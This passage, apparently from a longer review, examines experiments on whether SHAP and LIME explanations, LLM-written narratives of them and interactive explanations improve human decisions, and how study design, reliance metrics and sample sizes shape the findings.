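When shown LIME explanations, people abandoned more than half of their correct answers that conflicted with a wrong prediction. Their comments suggest that the scores interrupted their thinking. One participant described the task with highlighted biographies as "scan the pink, scan the blue". In ten cases, someone switched from the right profession to the model's wrong one. Their comments showed little confidence in their own view in three of these cases and agreement with the explanation in another three. In the other four, the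 participant disagreed with the explanation but followed the prediction anyway.

In the study by Chen and colleagues, the LIME scores gave some indication of when the model was wrong. The researchers marked the explanations in which the scores for and against the prediction nearly cancelled out. By their counts, the model was wrong in 64% of these cases and 26% of the rest. But when the model was wrong, participants reached the right answer about equally often whether the scores nearly cancelled (22%) or not (19%), and only a few mentioned the pattern. Scores that nearly cancel often mean that the model's confidence was low, so a single confidence score might have given much the same warning.

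The similar cases gave a clearer sign of a wrong prediction. When the model had been wrong about both of them, people usually concluded that it was wrong again, and they answered correctly 20 of 23 times. This inference never misled them, because the model was never wrong about both similar cases when its current prediction was right.

The study is small, and Chen and colleagues call the statistics exploratory. People did worse with LIME than they had alone on cases the model got wrong, but the study had no prediction-only arm, so the prediction by itself might have caused that. The comparison between the two explanations is more informative, and it fits poorly with Fok and Weld's argument, because the incomes of two similar people seem to have helped even though they cannot verify a third person's income.

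### Suspicion of gendered words

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) tested what happens when an explanation does look suspicious. They asked 600 online participants to decide whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher. One group saw only a model's recommendation, and two groups also saw words highlighted by LIME.

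The highlights came from two real models trained on separate vocabularies. One used words relevant to the job, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other used words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife". The researchers picked biographies on which the two models agreed, so every participant saw the same recommendations. Six of the 14 recommendations were wrong, and all six followed gender stereotypes. The models labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

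Participants who saw the gendered highlights considered the model less fair and overrode it more often than those who saw the job-related ones. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* puts the difference at 4.5 percentage points. However, the extra overrides were no more accurate, and accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups. People had noticed something true about the model, but this did not help them identify which recommendations were wrong.

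The design made this likely, because six of the 12 recommendations that fitted a stereotype were right and six were wrong. A person who overrode them out of general suspicion would be right half the time. In practice, a model that relies on pronouns might make more mistakes than that, and overriding it out of suspicion would then be right more often. Still, participants had the biographies in front of them, and neither kind of highlight helped them pick out the six errors.

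The overrides did change who suffered from the errors. Schoeffer and colleagues measured fairness as the difference between men's and women's error rates, calculated separately for professors and teachers. The recommendations mislabelled three of the four female professors and none of the three male professors. Among teachers, they mislabelled three of the four men and none of the three women. The difference was 75 percentage points in both occupations.

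Suppose a suspicious participant changes two of the women labelled as teachers to professors, and is right about one of them. The participant still has eight correct answers out of 14, but has now mislabelled two of the four female professors and one of the three female teachers, so the differences fall to 50 and 42 points. In the experiment, gendered highlights reduced such differences and job-related highlights increased them. The gendered highlights had mainly redistributed the mistakes, but an auditor who looked only at the gap between men and women might conclude that they had helped people find the model's mistakes.

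### Explanations that change what people believe

An explanation can change the beliefs people use to judge it. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied this with both LIME and SHAP in *Expl(AI)ned*.

In the LIME experiment, 607 laypeople decided whether to invest ten units of money in a series of borrowers. They doubled the money if the borrower repaid and lost it otherwise. For each borrower, they saw ten characteristics, such as patience, agreeableness and competitiveness. They first judged ten borrowers alone, then 20 with a prediction, and finally the original ten again without help. Half of the participants also saw LIME scores with the predictions. Nobody received feedback during the experiment. The table gives the share of decisions that would have earned the most money.

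| | Before | With help | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction and LIME | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

LIME made decisions significantly worse, even after it was no longer shown. In a meta-analysis, Haag describes people in this experiment as sometimes following wrong predictions, but Bauer and colleagues attribute the loss to people overruling correct ones. When the model predicted that a highly competitive borrower would repay, following the prediction was the better choice, but people with LIME scores overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people who saw only the prediction.

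Participants already distrusted competitive borrowers, and LIME showed them a large negative score for competitiveness. The model had already taken that into account when it predicted repayment, so anyone who marks the borrower down again after seeing the score counts the same evidence twice. The two groups expected the predictions to be about equally accurate, so the explanations had not simply made participants trust the model less.

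People also learned selectively. At first they gave the most weight to agreeableness, which LIME showed to be almost irrelevant to the prediction. They relied on it less while the scores were visible and went back to it once they were gone. Their distrust of competitive borrowers, which LIME had confirmed, increased and stayed higher.

In the SHAP experiment, 153 German property professionals estimated apartment prices. Before and after seeing the model's advice, they stated how much they thought a balcony, the location and the local share of Green voters added to or took off the price per square metre. These beliefs changed by an average of €299 among people who saw SHAP values, €165 among those who saw only predictions and €166 among those who had no help.

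Bauer and colleagues describe the new belief as a weighted average of the old belief and the SHAP value:

$$\text{new belief}=a\times\text{old belief}+(1-a)\times\text{SHAP value}$$

If an agent thought a balcony added €200, saw a SHAP value of €600 and gave her old belief a weight *a* of 0.75, her new estimate would be €300. In the experiment, SHAP values had about 50% more influence when they pointed in the same direction as the person's existing belief. This difference appeared only for beliefs people had stated confidently.

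Adopting the model's weighting of balconies may be useful learning if the model is right. But an expert who gradually comes to weigh things as the model does has less independent judgment for noticing its mistakes. The reported belief changes don't show whether this happened, because they measure how far people's beliefs moved, not whether people got better at spotting bad predictions.

### What an ideal reasoner would gain

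Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, start from a decision-maker without any of these weaknesses. She knows how every possible combination of information is related to the outcome, and she always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. If she can see the information *V*, her average payoff is

$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

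Here *s* is the true state, such as whether a borrower will default, and *u(a, s)* is the payoff from taking action *a* in that state. She picks the best action for each thing she might see, and the formula averages the payoffs.

Let *X* be the details of the case, *Ŷ* the prediction and *Z* the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that

$$R_{X,\hat Y,Z}=R_{X,\hat Y}$$

An explanation can save a loan officer work, but it gives her no new information about the borrower, because software computes it from the case and the prediction, and she already has both. If she has all the model's inputs, the prediction gives her no new information either. LIME's sampling makes its explanations vary, but this variation is random and unrelated to the borrower.

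Real people can't extract all the information in a case, so an explanation may help them. Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of people who could benefit. The first understands the details only roughly and may find SHAP or LIME scores easier to use than the raw data. The second understands the case but chooses unreliably, and can compare the scores with her own view to estimate whether the prediction is right. Someone who knows nothing about the task or the model can't make that comparison, and would benefit only if the explanation directly indicated the answer.

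Researchers can estimate how much any explanation could improve accuracy before they test one. Suppose 80% of borrowers repay, so approving everyone is right 80% of the time, and an ideal reader of the application forms would be right 88% of the time. Better use of the forms can then add at most eight percentage points. If loan officers with the prediction but no explanation already reach 86%, an explanation can add at most two points, unless it helps them use knowledge that is not on the form.

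Guo and colleagues applied the method to LIME and SHAP in a simulated decision about whether to order a biopsy based on chest X-rays. An ideal decision-maker with the X-rays and other patient data would do about a quarter better than the best single policy for all patients. LIME and SHAP explanations alone gave much less of that improvement, and less than showing similar cases did. No doctors took part, so the study shows that the explanations could not replace the patient data, but it did not test how well they would help a doctor interpret it.

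They also reanalysed the experiments by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews and by Bansal and colleagues on book and beer reviews. The table shows how much some of the explanations changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews: highlighted words | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Hotel reviews: two similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
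| Hotel reviews: random highlights | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Book reviews: LIME, predicted answer | +1 | 0 to 2 |
| Book reviews: LIME, both answers | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Beer reviews: LIME, predicted answer | −1 | −2 to 0 |
| Beer reviews: LIME, both answers | −2 | −3 to −1 |

The reanalysis calls the hotel-review highlights LIME explanations in one place, but its appendix describes them as weights from a linear classifier, as in the original study. Results based on these highlights are therefore indirect evidence about LIME.

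Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to what people could already do without explanations. Participants who judged hotel reviews with only the prediction captured about a fifth of the improvement an ideal reader could have made, which left much to gain. On the book and beer reviews, the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's decisions already reflected, except in the LIME highlights for the predicted answer on book reviews. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the disappointing results, but they applied it after those results were known.

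The random highlights fit this account less well. They carry no information about which words matter, yet they produced about two thirds of the gain from the real highlights, probably by making people follow a usually correct model more often. People had room to improve, which made the gain possible, but that doesn't show that they improved by understanding the highlights.

Guo and colleagues also reject Fok and Weld's claim that a useful explanation must let people verify the answer. A statement of the model's overall accuracy can help people decide how much to rely on their own knowledge, even though it is the same for every case and so can't be used to verify any particular answer. Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree, which narrows the disagreement. The study by Chen and colleagues supports Guo and colleagues' view, since seeing similar cases helped people by showing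 them where the model tends to fail.

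## Rewriting SHAP values as sentences and making explanations interactive

Many people, including data scientists and clinicians, misread SHAP charts, so the display may partly explain the weak results of decision studies. Researchers have tried using a language model to rewrite the scores as a short text, and letting people change the inputs to see how the prediction changes. If the display is the main problem, these changes should make people's decisions more accurate, but so far they have mostly improved people's ratings of the explanations.

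### From scores to a short text

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) describes the usual steps for turning SHAP values into sentences. Software computes ordinary SHAP values for one prediction, ranks them by absolute value, and puts the largest into a prompt with some background on the task. A language model then writes the text.

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) includes an example about house prices. The prompt listed each input's value and SHAP value, such as a living area of 2,090 square feet with a SHAP value of +16,382.07. The resulting text attributed about $16,400 of the predicted price to the living space.

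A text like this only restates the scores, whereas a narrative connects the inputs in a story of causes and effects. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) presents XAIStories, an early system that aims to produce such narratives. In the SHAP version, SHAPstories, GPT-4 receives a table with the value and SHAP value of every input, and instructions to write a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made its prediction. The story must focus on the largest scores, end with a summary and be at most eight sentences long.

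GPT-4's prompt also includes whether the prediction was correct. Nobody knows this when deciding a new case, so a system in real use would have to generate its stories without this information.

### Omissions, errors and invented reasons

A few sentences can't cover every input. Suppose a loan model has 25 inputs. The four largest scores add 12 percentage points to a borrower's estimated risk, and the other 21 together subtract 10. A text covering only those four would make the borrower seem risky, although the estimate is only two points above average. A chart can avoid this by showing the combined effect of the other 21 in one bar. Some lay participants in the XAIStories surveys complained that the stories covered too few inputs.

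The text can also contain factual errors. In a sample story from Martens and colleagues, a rejected loan applicant lives in his own house, but in the data he rents. In *LLMs for XAI*, Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024) rated texts, each describing three SHAP values, on a scale from 0 for a factual error to 2 for no errors. GPT-3.5's texts averaged 1.21 and GPT-4's averaged 1.79.

In the Explingo tests, every text GPT-4o wrote received the top accuracy score when the prompt contained no examples of the preferred style. With five hand-written examples, the texts became shorter and more natural, but their average accuracy score fell from 4.0 to 3.1 out of 4. GPT-4o also graded the texts. It had agreed with human labels on 48 of 50 test texts, but Zytek and colleagues found that it later rejected a correct statement about a mushroom, so grading mistakes may explain some of the fall.

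Invented reasons are harder to catch. In one SHAPstory, a student's poor health "could be affecting their ability to focus on academics". The SHAP value shows only how the health field moved the prediction, and the data contain nothing about the student's concentration. *How good is my story?* (2024) therefore separates claims that a program can check against the SHAP table from assumptions that the table can't confirm. Five of the 36 data scientists in one XAIStories survey objected to such assumptions.

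Explingo suggests that a future system could add more of this background. For example, it could explain why a model predicts a higher price for a house built in 1930 by mentioning the better materials and unique history of older houses. This might help a reader learn from the model if the reason is true. But a language model can probably find an equally sensible reason for a mistaken pattern. Snow exposed the husky classifier's mistake because it was an absurd reason to call a dog a wolf, and a sentence about wolves living in cold places would have made the same evidence sound reasonable.

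Leaving out a value can also hide a mistake. In the invented loan application with the mistyped income, the officer might have noticed the error because the chart showed "$6,200" beside the bar. If a sentence had instead given only "the applicant's low income" as the reason, she would have had no figure to question.

### What people preferred and what they understood

In the pilot study by Zytek and colleagues, 20 online participants saw bar charts and texts explaining the same six predictions. Twelve preferred the texts and four preferred the charts. On average, participants rated the texts 3.86 out of 5 for helping them know when to trust the algorithm, compared with 3.09 for the charts. They made no decisions, so the study can't show whether either format actually helped them know this. The researchers also used their best-rated texts, so typical texts would probably have compared less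 favourably with the charts.

The XAIStories surveys produced even higher ratings. The 66 lay participants found the SHAPstories convincing 93.2% of the time, though they had no SHAP chart to compare them with. Because the predictions could be wrong, a convincing story was not always a good thing. The 36 data scientists, who also saw SHAP charts, found the stories convincing 77.8% of the time. Only 38.9% of them thought the stories made them more confident in their own understanding, but 91.7% thought the stories would do so for a general audience.

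Martens and colleagues also tested comprehension by asking 68 lay people four kinds of question about a credit model, once with a story and once with a SHAP chart.

| Question | With a story | With a SHAP chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentence best summarises the reasons for the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changes in two inputs affect the model's decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the story or chart? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
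| Which credit decision would you make? | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first three rows show the share of correct answers, and the last shows how often people made the same decision as the model. The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant.

The 50-point gain on the first question is the best evidence here that the display matters, but it probably overstates the gain in understanding. People had to pick the best summary, and the prompt required every story to end with a summary, so they could match the two without understanding much about the model. Each question also concerned a different applicant, so the cases shown with stories may have been easier.

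Better comprehension did not bring people's credit decisions closer to the model's. Closer agreement would not necessarily have made the decisions better. The survey did not measure whether the decisions were right, so the paper's suggestion that such stories support better decisions remains untested.

### Adding a text to the chart

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, kept the chart and added text beside it. Their 128 online participants viewed seven explanation charts, including one from LIME and two from SHAP. They saw each chart once alone and once with text that GPT-5.6 Sol generated from an image of the chart and background on the model being explained. After each viewing, they rated on a five-point scale whether they understood how that model worked and whether they trusted its prediction.

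The texts raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Both ratings rose significantly for the LIME chart and both SHAP charts. People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most, as one would expect if the texts helped newcomers read the charts.

These ratings measure stated trust and how well people felt they understood. The study did not test their knowledge of the model or ask them to decide any cases. Truss and colleagues also found that the rise in trust closely followed the rise in perceived understanding, but this is weak evidence that one caused the other because the same people gave both ratings at the same time.

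The language model was also prompted to present the chart as a decision-support tool and to include any accuracy improvements from the original studies. For a chart of a faulty circuit board, participants therefore read that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. This chart had the largest gain in perceived understanding and one of the two largest gains in trust. The endorsement may have contributed to these gains, though the charts differed in many other ways.

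In an earlier round with 63 people and texts generated by the older GPT-4o, ratings rose by similar amounts, 0.43 points for understanding and 0.30 for trust. Using a more capable model to write the texts does not seem to have made much difference.

### Neutral and persuasive texts in a decision task

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) measured the decisions of 320 people recruited online. Half judged whether someone's income was above a threshold, and half judged whether a pupil would pass a course. For each task, 40 people saw only a prediction, and three other groups of 40 also saw a text that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

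GPT-4o made the predictions and wrote the texts from the details of each case. It used no SHAP or LIME scores, so the experiment is indirect evidence about those methods. GPT-4o's predictions were correct about 67% to 69% of the time for pupils and 72% to 76% for incomes.

Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether the answer was right. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions (p = 0.44), though with 80 people in each, the study could easily have missed a difference of a point or two. Reliance did differ (p = 0.03). People followed the model significantly more often with the neutral text than with the prediction alone. The somewhat persuasive text had a similar but less certain effect (p < 0.09), and the extremely persuasive text seemed to increase reliance less, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off.

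Marusich and colleagues also analyzed correct and wrong predictions separately. The texts increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones. This fits the null result for accuracy, but they did not plan the analysis in advance or report a significance test for it.

People also took longer to answer after reading the extremely persuasive texts. The timer started only once the whole text had appeared, so the measured times left out most of the reading.

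### Language models as stand-ins for readers

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested texts written from SHAP values. The study had no human participants. In all five experiments, the judges were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the language models that had written the texts. They made 2,730 judgments about a model that predicted a household's weekly electricity use. The judges were always given the SHAP values, with or without a text.

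| Experiment and task | Correct without a text | Correct with a text |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimate the size of the prediction's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| 2. Same task, repeated | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| 2. Same task, with a text about a different week | 45.0% | 45.8% |
| 3. Predict how the output changes when three inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| 4. Study five examples, then estimate the error of a new prediction | 36.4% | 40.5% |
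| 5. Recognise a reliable prediction | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| 5. Recognise an unreliable prediction | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four experiments was significant. The second experiment repeated the task of the first with what appears to be the same information, but accuracy with a text was almost nine points higher than in the first. This gap is larger than any gain or loss from the texts in these experiments, so small differences are weak evidence that the texts had an effect.

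The result was clearer in the fifth experiment, where the researchers made the predictions misleading by replacing the household's recent electricity use with figures that were too low for cold weeks and too high for warm ones. The texts described these false figures as if they were correct. Judges who saw a text called more predictions reliable in both rows and recognised only half as many of the unreliable ones as judges who saw no text.

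Lukassen and colleagues also conclude that the mere presence of a text raises confidence. In the second experiment, average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without a text, 3.95 with the right text and 3.90 with a text about another week. But the increase with the irrelevant text was just short of significant (p = 0.051), and in the first experiment, adding the text to the SHAP values and error figures did not significantly raise confidence.

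How far this applies to people is uncertain. Language models can read a table of SHAP values, so a written explanation may help them less than it would help a person who can't. The researchers expect fluent writing to mislead people even more. The skin-image study gives this some support, since explanations from a language model raised people's confidence even when the model was wrong.

None of these studies compared people's decisions on the same cases with a prediction alone, with a SHAP chart, and with a text written from the same SHAP values. That comparison, with separate results for correct and incorrect predictions, would show much more directly whether the display or the content causes the problem.

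### Letting people change the inputs

Bansal and colleagues tested highlights for both possible answers, which give people more evidence. Interactive explanations let people query the model themselves. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) compared interactive explanations with fixed ones in three tasks, each with 1,296 participants in six groups. In one task, participants predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. In another, they predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. In the third, they identified people's professions from short biographies.

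The explanations came from the coefficients of a linear classifier, so the results provide indirect evidence about SHAP and LIME. The researchers did use a method related to LIME, but only to choose the training examples.

The fixed version coloured the important inputs and showed the prediction. The interactive version also let people change a defendant's details, such as age or number of previous arrests, and see how the prediction changed. They could delete words from the biographies. Everyone practised on a few examples and then judged 20 cases.

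Among people who had help while deciding, those who used interactive explanations throughout were more likely, in both tasks about defendants, to call the help useful than those who had only fixed explanations. The difference was not significant in the biography task. Interactive explanations did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce over-reliance in any task. In the pretrial task, over-reliance was highest in the fully interactive group, though not significantly higher than with fixed explanations.

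The experiment had no prediction-only arm. Interaction made the study take longer, about 12 minutes compared with about seven in the other groups.

Liu and colleagues also asked participants which inputs had influenced their decisions most. In the reoffending task, people who had used the interactive version named race and sex more often. In the pretrial task, they named age and type of offence more often and previous convictions less often. The researchers suspect that the freedom to explore reinforced existing biases. People may also have named race because they noticed a pattern in the data, where race was among the three inputs most strongly correlated with reoffending.

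In pilot sessions with 15 people, some hardly touched the controls and others played with them at length. One participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." A slider can show that the prediction would change if the defendant were five years older, but the participant still has to judge the defendant at his actual age, and the slider gives no new information about him.

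## How the design of a study can decide its result

Liu and colleagues compared interactive explanations only with fixed ones, so their experiment could not show whether either was better than a prediction alone. Some design choices can also make an explanation look useful or useless regardless of how it affects people's judgement.

### The comparison arm

To separate the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction, a study needs a comparison group that sees the prediction alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise the Prescience experiment for leaving this group out. The result also depends on whether the group sees the model's confidence. Bansal and colleagues included it, which makes it harder for an explanation to show a further benefit, because people can already use a good confidence score to anticipate many of the model's mistakes. The raw scores from their neural network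 did not match how often it was right, so they corrected them before the experiment. LIME might add more in a workplace that displays uncorrected scores.

A SHAP chart can also reveal the model's confidence indirectly. The difference in total length between the bars on each side shows roughly how close the model was to the opposite answer. If people do better with a SHAP chart than with the prediction alone, they may have used this hint and ignored the individual bars. To separate the effect of the bars from the effect of confidence, a study needs four arms: the prediction alone, with confidence, with SHAP, and with both. Zhang and colleagues included the first three.

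### How the model's skill compares with people's

Bansal and colleagues list eight earlier experiments in which explanations seemed to help. When a paper reported several experiments, they chose the one in which people and the model performed most similarly, which gave the human-AI team its best chance of outperforming both the person and the model alone. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how far the model's help moved people from their unaided score towards the model's score.

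| Task | Measure | People alone | Model alone | Person and model | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Accuracy | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% | 65% |
| Fake hotel reviews, second study | Accuracy | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% | 61% |
| Income | Accuracy | 65% | 75% | 73% | 80% |
| Loan defaults | Rescaled score | 0 | 1 | 0.682 | 68% |
| Hypoxemia | AUC | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 80% |
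| Fat content of meals | Accuracy | 46% | 75% | 74% | 97% |
| House prices | Average error | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 | 76% |
| Quiz questions | No figures | – | – | – | – |

The model alone did better than the team in all seven experiments for which there are figures. For the quiz questions, the original researchers reported only that the model outperformed top trivia players. The income row comes from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues and the hypoxemia row from one by Lundberg and colleagues, both of which tested SHAP.

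People could have achieved these gains without judging a single prediction. Suppose someone takes the model's answer on a random 65% of the hotel reviews and gives her own on the rest. Her expected accuracy is

$$0.65\times87.0\%+0.35\times51.1\%\approx74.4\%$$

which is almost exactly the team's score. This doesn't prove that participants behaved this way, but the accuracy figure can't rule it out. Schoeffer and colleagues, in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, make the same point in general terms: following a good model more often raises expected accuracy even if people are no better at telling right advice from wrong. Anything that makes people more compliant, including a placebo explanation, will then look helpful.

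Matching the model's accuracy to people's removes this easy gain, but it does not guarantee that the two can be more accurate together. If a person and a model are each right on 80% of cases and fail on the same 20%, no way of choosing between their answers can raise accuracy above 80%. If their mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right 96% of the time. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people struggled with many of the same cases as the model, so even a SHAP chart that revealed every doubtful prediction might not have made them more accurate.

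### Predicting the model or making the decision

Researchers sometimes use simulation tests in place of decision studies because they are easier to run and need no expertise in the task. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether this substitution works. Their experiments used 24 photographs of meals and the question of whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what a simulated AI would answer. In another, 102 people answered the question themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation.

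The AI's explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Everyone who saw explanations saw one kind for half of the meals and the other kind for the rest. Neither kind is a feature attribution from SHAP or LIME, so the study provides indirect evidence about those methods.

| | Predicting the AI: similar meals | Predicting the AI: ingredients | Deciding: similar meals | Deciding: ingredients |
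|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI made a mistake | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers trusted and preferred explanations that showed similar meals, while people who made the decision trusted and preferred explanations that listed ingredients. The prediction task also did not show that similar meals would help people catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people making the decision did worst with the ingredient lists, which a designer relying on their ratings would have chosen.

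The similar meals probably helped because they made some of the AI's mistakes visible. For a plate of churros with chocolate, the AI showed sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce as a similar meal. SHAP and LIME explanations rarely reveal a mistake this clearly.

Buçinca and colleagues think the two tasks gave different results because they required different amounts of attention. Someone predicting the AI's decision has to study the explanation, while someone judging a meal can skip it. Comments from Bansal and colleagues' participants fit this account. Of those who saw explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% described using them to check the model's reasoning.

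Asking people to think aloud may change how they use explanations. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the decision task with 11 people who talked through their reasoning, and eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as people had in the simulation test. The researchers suspect that talking made participants examine the explanations more closely. But most of the 11 were graduate students, while the earlier participants were online workers, so the difference in participants may also explain the result.

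### Agreement, over-reliance and trust

Raees and Papangelis found three definitions of appropriate reliance in the 22 studies they reviewed. Ten studies used the traditional definition, and ten used the two-stage definition, which leaves out cases where the person's first answer matched the advice. The other two used a "dominance" definition, which describes whether the technology influenced the person for better or worse. The table shows how each definition classifies the same behaviour.

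| First answer, advice, final answer | Traditional | Two-stage | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |

In the last row, "over-reliance" describes someone who corrected her own mistake by taking good advice.

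How a study defines over-reliance can change its result substantially. Suppose a model is wrong on 20 cases in a yes-or-no task. Before seeing the advice, a participant makes the same mistake on 12 of them, and she keeps those answers afterward. She starts out right on the other eight but switches to the model's wrong answer on two. Her over-reliance is 14 out of 20 (70%) by the traditional definition and two out of eight (25%) by the two-stage one. A more skilled participant might start out right on 16 of the 20 and also change a quarter of those answers. Her over-reliance would be 40% by the traditional definition and still 25% by the two-stage one. The traditional figure therefore depends partly on how good people are at the task, even if the advice influences them equally.

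Eight of the 22 studies reported how often people agreed with the model, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Neither figure shows whether they did so in the right cases. Schoeffer and colleagues add that two explanations can raise accuracy equally while moving agreement in opposite directions. If a model is right on 70 of 100 cases, people who follow 55 of its correct predictions and 15 of its wrong ones are 70% accurate. One explanation might lead them to follow 62 correct predictions and 17 wrong ones, and another might lead them to follow 53 and 8. Both raise accuracy to 75%, but the first raises agreement from 70 cases to 79, while the second lowers it to 61.

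*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates following a model too often from following it in the wrong cases. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who follows the model equally often but chooses the best cases for it. Suppose a person and a model disagree on 20 yes-or-no cases. The model is right on eight of the ten where it is confident and three of the ten where it is doubtful. Following only the confident predictions gives 15 correct answers. A person who follows 14 predictions, seven of each kind chosen at random, can expect 10.4. If she followed all ten confident predictions and four doubtful ones, she could expect 13.4. She can therefore expect to lose 1.6 correct answers by following too many predictions and 3 by choosing the wrong ones. An explanation that helps people judge the model should reduce the second loss.

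A trust rating combines all of this into an overall impression. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people who felt more connected to an AI, on a scale that included questions about trust, made more accurate decisions (correlation 0.26) but also over-relied on it more (0.22). Both can happen if these people follow a usually correct model more often. The explanations did not come from SHAP or LIME, but the same problem affects any study that reports higher trust as a success.

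### How many people and cases a study needs

The number of people needed in each arm depends on the standardized mean difference *d* that researchers want to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, they need about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}\approx\frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people per arm. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For the average effect of 0.09 that Haag found, *n* is about 1,940. With 100 people per arm, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.40 or more, which is four percentage points if individual scores have a standard deviation of ten. With nine per arm, as in Zhang and colleagues' SHAP experiment, the difference has to be about 1.4.

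The studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis recruited 309 people on average. A study of that size with three arms would have about 103 people in each, usually too few to detect an effect of 0.09.

Small studies can also exaggerate an effect. With 100 people per arm, a difference has to reach about 0.28 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.09, about one study in ten will find a significant difference, and nearly all of those will report a benefit at least three times its true size. If journals prefer significant results, readers will mostly see these exaggerated ones.

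The number of cases also matters, because a score based on fewer answers depends more on luck. If everyone has a 75% chance of getting each case right, their scores will have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points over eight cases but only six over 50. Reliably detecting a gain of one point would take about 3,700 people per arm with eight cases and 590 with 50. Real studies need more, since people also differ in skill. Over-reliance is even harder to measure because only the cases where the AI is wrong count. If a study includes only three or eight of the AI's mistakes and they are untypical, recruiting more people can't make up for that.

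Some analyses make a study look larger than it is. In Buçinca and colleagues' decision task, the gain from 68% to 74% with explanations was significant (p = 0.02), but only 19 people saw the recommendation alone. The test appears to treat about 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent, although answers from the same person tend to be alike. If people differed much in skill, the p-value overstates the evidence. Buçinca and colleagues do report the same main results from a nearly identical repeat, which is stronger evidence than the p-value.

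### Wrong predictions and feedback

Researchers often show participants more mistakes than a model normally makes, because they can measure over-reliance only when the model is wrong. In Jakubik and colleagues' loan experiment, a model that was 85% accurate in tests was wrong on four of the 12 loans people judged.

Including more of a model's mistakes in a study can hide an explanation's effect on people's accuracy. In a yes-or-no task, an explanation might make people follow both correct and wrong predictions ten percentage points more often. This would raise their accuracy by 7.4 points if the model were 87% accurate, but would not change it if the model were 50% accurate.

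When a study reports results separately for correct and wrong predictions, readers can estimate how accurate participants would have been if the model had made more or fewer mistakes. The estimate is rough, because people who see a model fail on every third case will probably rely on it less. The order of the mistakes may matter too. Buçinca and colleagues put the model's mistakes at questions 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 and 23, so nobody began with a long run of good advice, whereas Bergomi and colleagues' clinicians saw five correct predictions first.

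The pattern of a model's mistakes can also affect what people learn. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with help from one model trained on balanced data and another trained on too many dengue cases. The unbalanced model made it harder for people to judge when to rely on the advice. They improved over time with the balanced one. The experiment did not test SHAP or LIME, but it suggests that an explanation's apparent effect may depend on which mistakes people see and how long they have to learn from them.

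Feedback makes such learning easier. After learning that several answers were wrong, one participant in Bansal and colleagues' study "just switched to going with Marvin's recommendation every time" (Marvin was the AI). Such feedback can improve performance in the prediction-only arm, which leaves less for an explanation to add. Jakubik and colleagues gave feedback only during three practice loans, which is closer to real lending, where a default may take years to appear.

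### Pay

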